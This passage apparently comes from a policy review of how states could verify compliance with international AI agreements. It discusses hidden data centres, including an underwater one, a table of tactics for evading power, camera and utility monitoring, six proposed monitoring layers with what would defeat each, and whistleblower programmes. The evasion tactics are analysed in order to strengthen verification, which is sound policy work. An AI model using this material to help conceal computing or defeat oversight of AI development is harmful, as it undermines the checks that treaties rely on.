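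At a smaller scale, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the upper end would be difficult to hide. They estimate that the largest hidden cluster could have at most about a million chips, based on how many chips have no known owner.

### When hiding from one signal exposes another

Some measures that defeat one signal make the operator easier to find with another. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) analyses a hypothetical example, a seabed data centre with the computing power of 100,000 H100s. It would draw 150 to 200 megawatts and consist of 75 to 100 pods. At a depth of about 35 metres, like today's commercial pods, it would be invisible to satellite cameras and radar, and thermal cameras would probably miss it too.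 The paper estimates that a current of 0.17 metres a second, slower than most coastal water, would limit surface warming to 0.3 °C, which is within natural variation.

Building the data centre would be much harder to hide. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and the shipyards that can make such pressure vessels are large and visible from above. About 60 ships worldwide lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay suitable power cables. These ships carry transponders, and radar satellites can help find any whose transponders are switched off.

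The pods would also need repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have a fault about every half hour. The operator could install spare equipment and route work around many of the faults, but Teague and colleagues expect that ships would still have to return regularly.

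An operator that knew all this would probably stay on land. Teague and colleagues consider an ordinary-looking industrial building easier to hide, because deliveries and staff there attract little notice. Conflicts between signals therefore protect the monitor only if they affect every good option the operator has, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| What the operator does | What it avoids | What it may expose | Evidence |
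|---|---|---|---|
| Builds underwater | Cameras and heat sensors | Shipyards, cable ships, repair visits | Detailed estimates by Teague and colleagues, but no field test |
| Disguises the rhythm of training | Power meter | Extra chips or a longer run | Measured extra computation, but no test of whether other signals reveal it |
| Builds underground | Cameras | More accomplices | Judgement of Baker and colleagues |
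| Generates its own power | Utility records | Generators, fuel deliveries, exhaust heat | Turbine permits help reveal open sites; conjecture for hidden ones |
| Spreads chips over many sites | Detection of large buildings and loads | More staff and suppliers | Conjecture, with arguments on both sides |

Baker and colleagues argue that an extremely dispersed network of chips would probably involve many accomplices, while Koopmanschap and Barten argue that smaller sites leave fewer traces. Both could be right, since spreading chips across more sites may increase the total number of people who know while making each site harder to notice. Neither paper estimates which effect is larger.

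### Six layers of monitoring

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of monitoring, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement by itself. In the technical layers, AI chips sign records of the programs and data they use, network taps copy traffic between chips, and sensors measure things such as power draw. The monitor compares the results with the declared work, partly by rerunning it. The remaining layers rely on people. Employees may report a violation through a whistleblower programme or reveal it by accident in an interview, and intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers.

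| Layer | What the monitor has to trust | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's design, manufacture and keys | A design flaw, a backdoor or a stolen key |
| Network taps | The taps, and that they cover the relevant traffic | Traffic that avoids the taps or that the monitor can't decrypt |
| Power meters and other sensors | The sensors and the computers that re-run work | Hidden work within the margin of error, or false work that passes the checks |
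| Whistleblower programmes | That some insiders know enough and dare to report | A small, loyal or frightened team |
| Staff interviews | That a group can't keep up a convincing lie | Well-rehearsed staff, or interviews with the wrong people |
| National intelligence | The agencies' skill and honesty | Good counter-intelligence |

Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent. This seems right for a chip flaw, which wouldn't affect a whistleblower or a separate power meter, but it is less convincing for hidden sites. Taps and meters can't measure chips that the monitor hasn't found, so all three technical layers depend on tracking chips or on locks that stop chips from doing forbidden work. Locks don't help with older chips that lack them, so an operator that hid a stock of such chips before the agreement could get past every technical layer. The people-based layers also share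 a weakness, because a small, loyal and closely watched team is less likely to report violations, make mistakes in interviews or talk to foreign agents.

The layers can also protect one another. An operator that attacks the technical layers needs specialists to defeat the chips' security, so more people learn what it is doing. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A monitor might be able to identify most of the leading ones and give them a chance to report.

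The six layers are still a proposal, based on published research and 18 expert interviews. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on a long list of problems.

### A more pessimistic starting point

Harack and colleagues asked what would still work if conditions were bad for the monitor. They assume that operators can split training among small sites at almost no cost, that better algorithms rapidly increase what each chip can achieve, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties cover even this work. They conclude that states couldn't verify detailed rules on data-centre computation today, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons.

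For data centres, Harack and colleagues propose two systems that could run in parallel. One uses security features that some AI chips already have, and the other uses new network hardware that commits to a record of all traffic. A flaw in the chips' security features wouldn't necessarily defeat the network hardware. But both systems check their records in a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, so an operator that secretly gained control of that data centre could defeat both at once. Harack and colleagues say it isn't yet clear that anyone can build such a facility.

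Harack and colleagues disagree most with Baker and colleagues about people-based methods. Baker and colleagues count them as half of their layers, while Harack and colleagues don't want an agreement to depend on them, because these methods may be unreliable and could expose secrets. The disagreement comes partly from different assumptions, since interviewing engineers at a commercial AI company is much less sensitive than interviewing those at an intelligence agency.

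### What insiders can reveal

An operator that knows an alarm threshold can stay below it, but knowing how a whistleblower programme works is much less useful to it. Publicising the programme lets employees know what counts as a violation, where to report it and what protection they can expect, while the operator still doesn't know which of them will report. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also suggests sting operations, in which investigators pretend to recruit people for a secret project. Publicity helps monitoring here too, because anyone who receives a real offer has to wonder whether it is a trap.

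Large AI projects have many potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many people who built the data centres or supplied equipment. If each of 300 insiders independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. With 30 insiders, it would be 26%. The operator therefore has a reason to keep its team small, which becomes easier as AI does more of the research.

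Nobody knows whether 1% is realistic. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) looks at past cases, but these can't show how often insiders expose secret programmes, because they don't include programmes that nobody exposed.

Individual examples give mixed evidence about whether large projects can stay secret. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. The American public learned its purpose only in August 1945, but spies inside the project had already passed some of its secrets to the Soviet Union.

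Information from insiders and witnesses can also arrive late or be wrong. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, has published American intelligence reports from 1957 that drew on interviews with defectors and other sources. One report, issued more than a year after the event, describes a Soviet nuclear test that the witness dated to 8 December. It was probably the hydrogen bomb test of 22 November 1955. US intelligence also misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes before the 2003 war, a failure that Ifri, a French think tank, examines in a paper on nuclear intelligence. One of the sources US intelligence used was a defector who had invented his account of mobile biological weapons laboratories.

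A repressive state can make insiders much less useful. It can vet them, divide the work so that few understand the whole project, watch their communications and threaten their families. Harack and colleagues note that a state could show inspectors its official staff rules while secretly using loyalty tests and threats. Such tests and threats also make insiders' decisions less independent. If there is a 50% chance that every insider is too afraid to report, the chance of a report can't exceed 50%, whether there are 300 insiders or 3,000.

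Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the operator to regularly send relevant employees to a building the monitor controls. Every visit would last the same time, so the operator couldn't tell who had reported something. Employees could also compare the operator's declarations with what they know about their own work. The state might send impostors, but the monitor could test whether visitors know what their jobs require, and an impostor could report the deception.

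Rewards might persuade more people to talk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines their tips help bring in, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that a state may see such rewards as paying its citizens to defect.

### Time, money and access

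Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, because they need no new hardware. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that a stronger system covering more computing power would take one to three years of intense work. New functions in AI chips would take several years to reach enough of the world's computing power. Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but inspectors with enough physical access could often make up for missing technology. States that want an agreement sooner may therefore have to accept more intrusive inspections.

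Costs depend heavily on how much existing hardware the monitor can keep. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Adding sensors to existing chips avoids that expense, but keeping the margin of error small might require a sensor on every chip, or millions in total. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but would leave more room for hidden work.

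Each new signal can also reveal more of the operator's secrets and gives the operator another device to check for hidden functions, so a state may accept a few instruments and refuse a dozen. If the monitor can add only one signal, the best choice may not be the one with the highest detection rate. If the first signal detects 60% of violations, a second that also detects 60% adds nothing when the same measure always defeats both. A second that detects only 30% but fails independently of the first raises the total to 72%.
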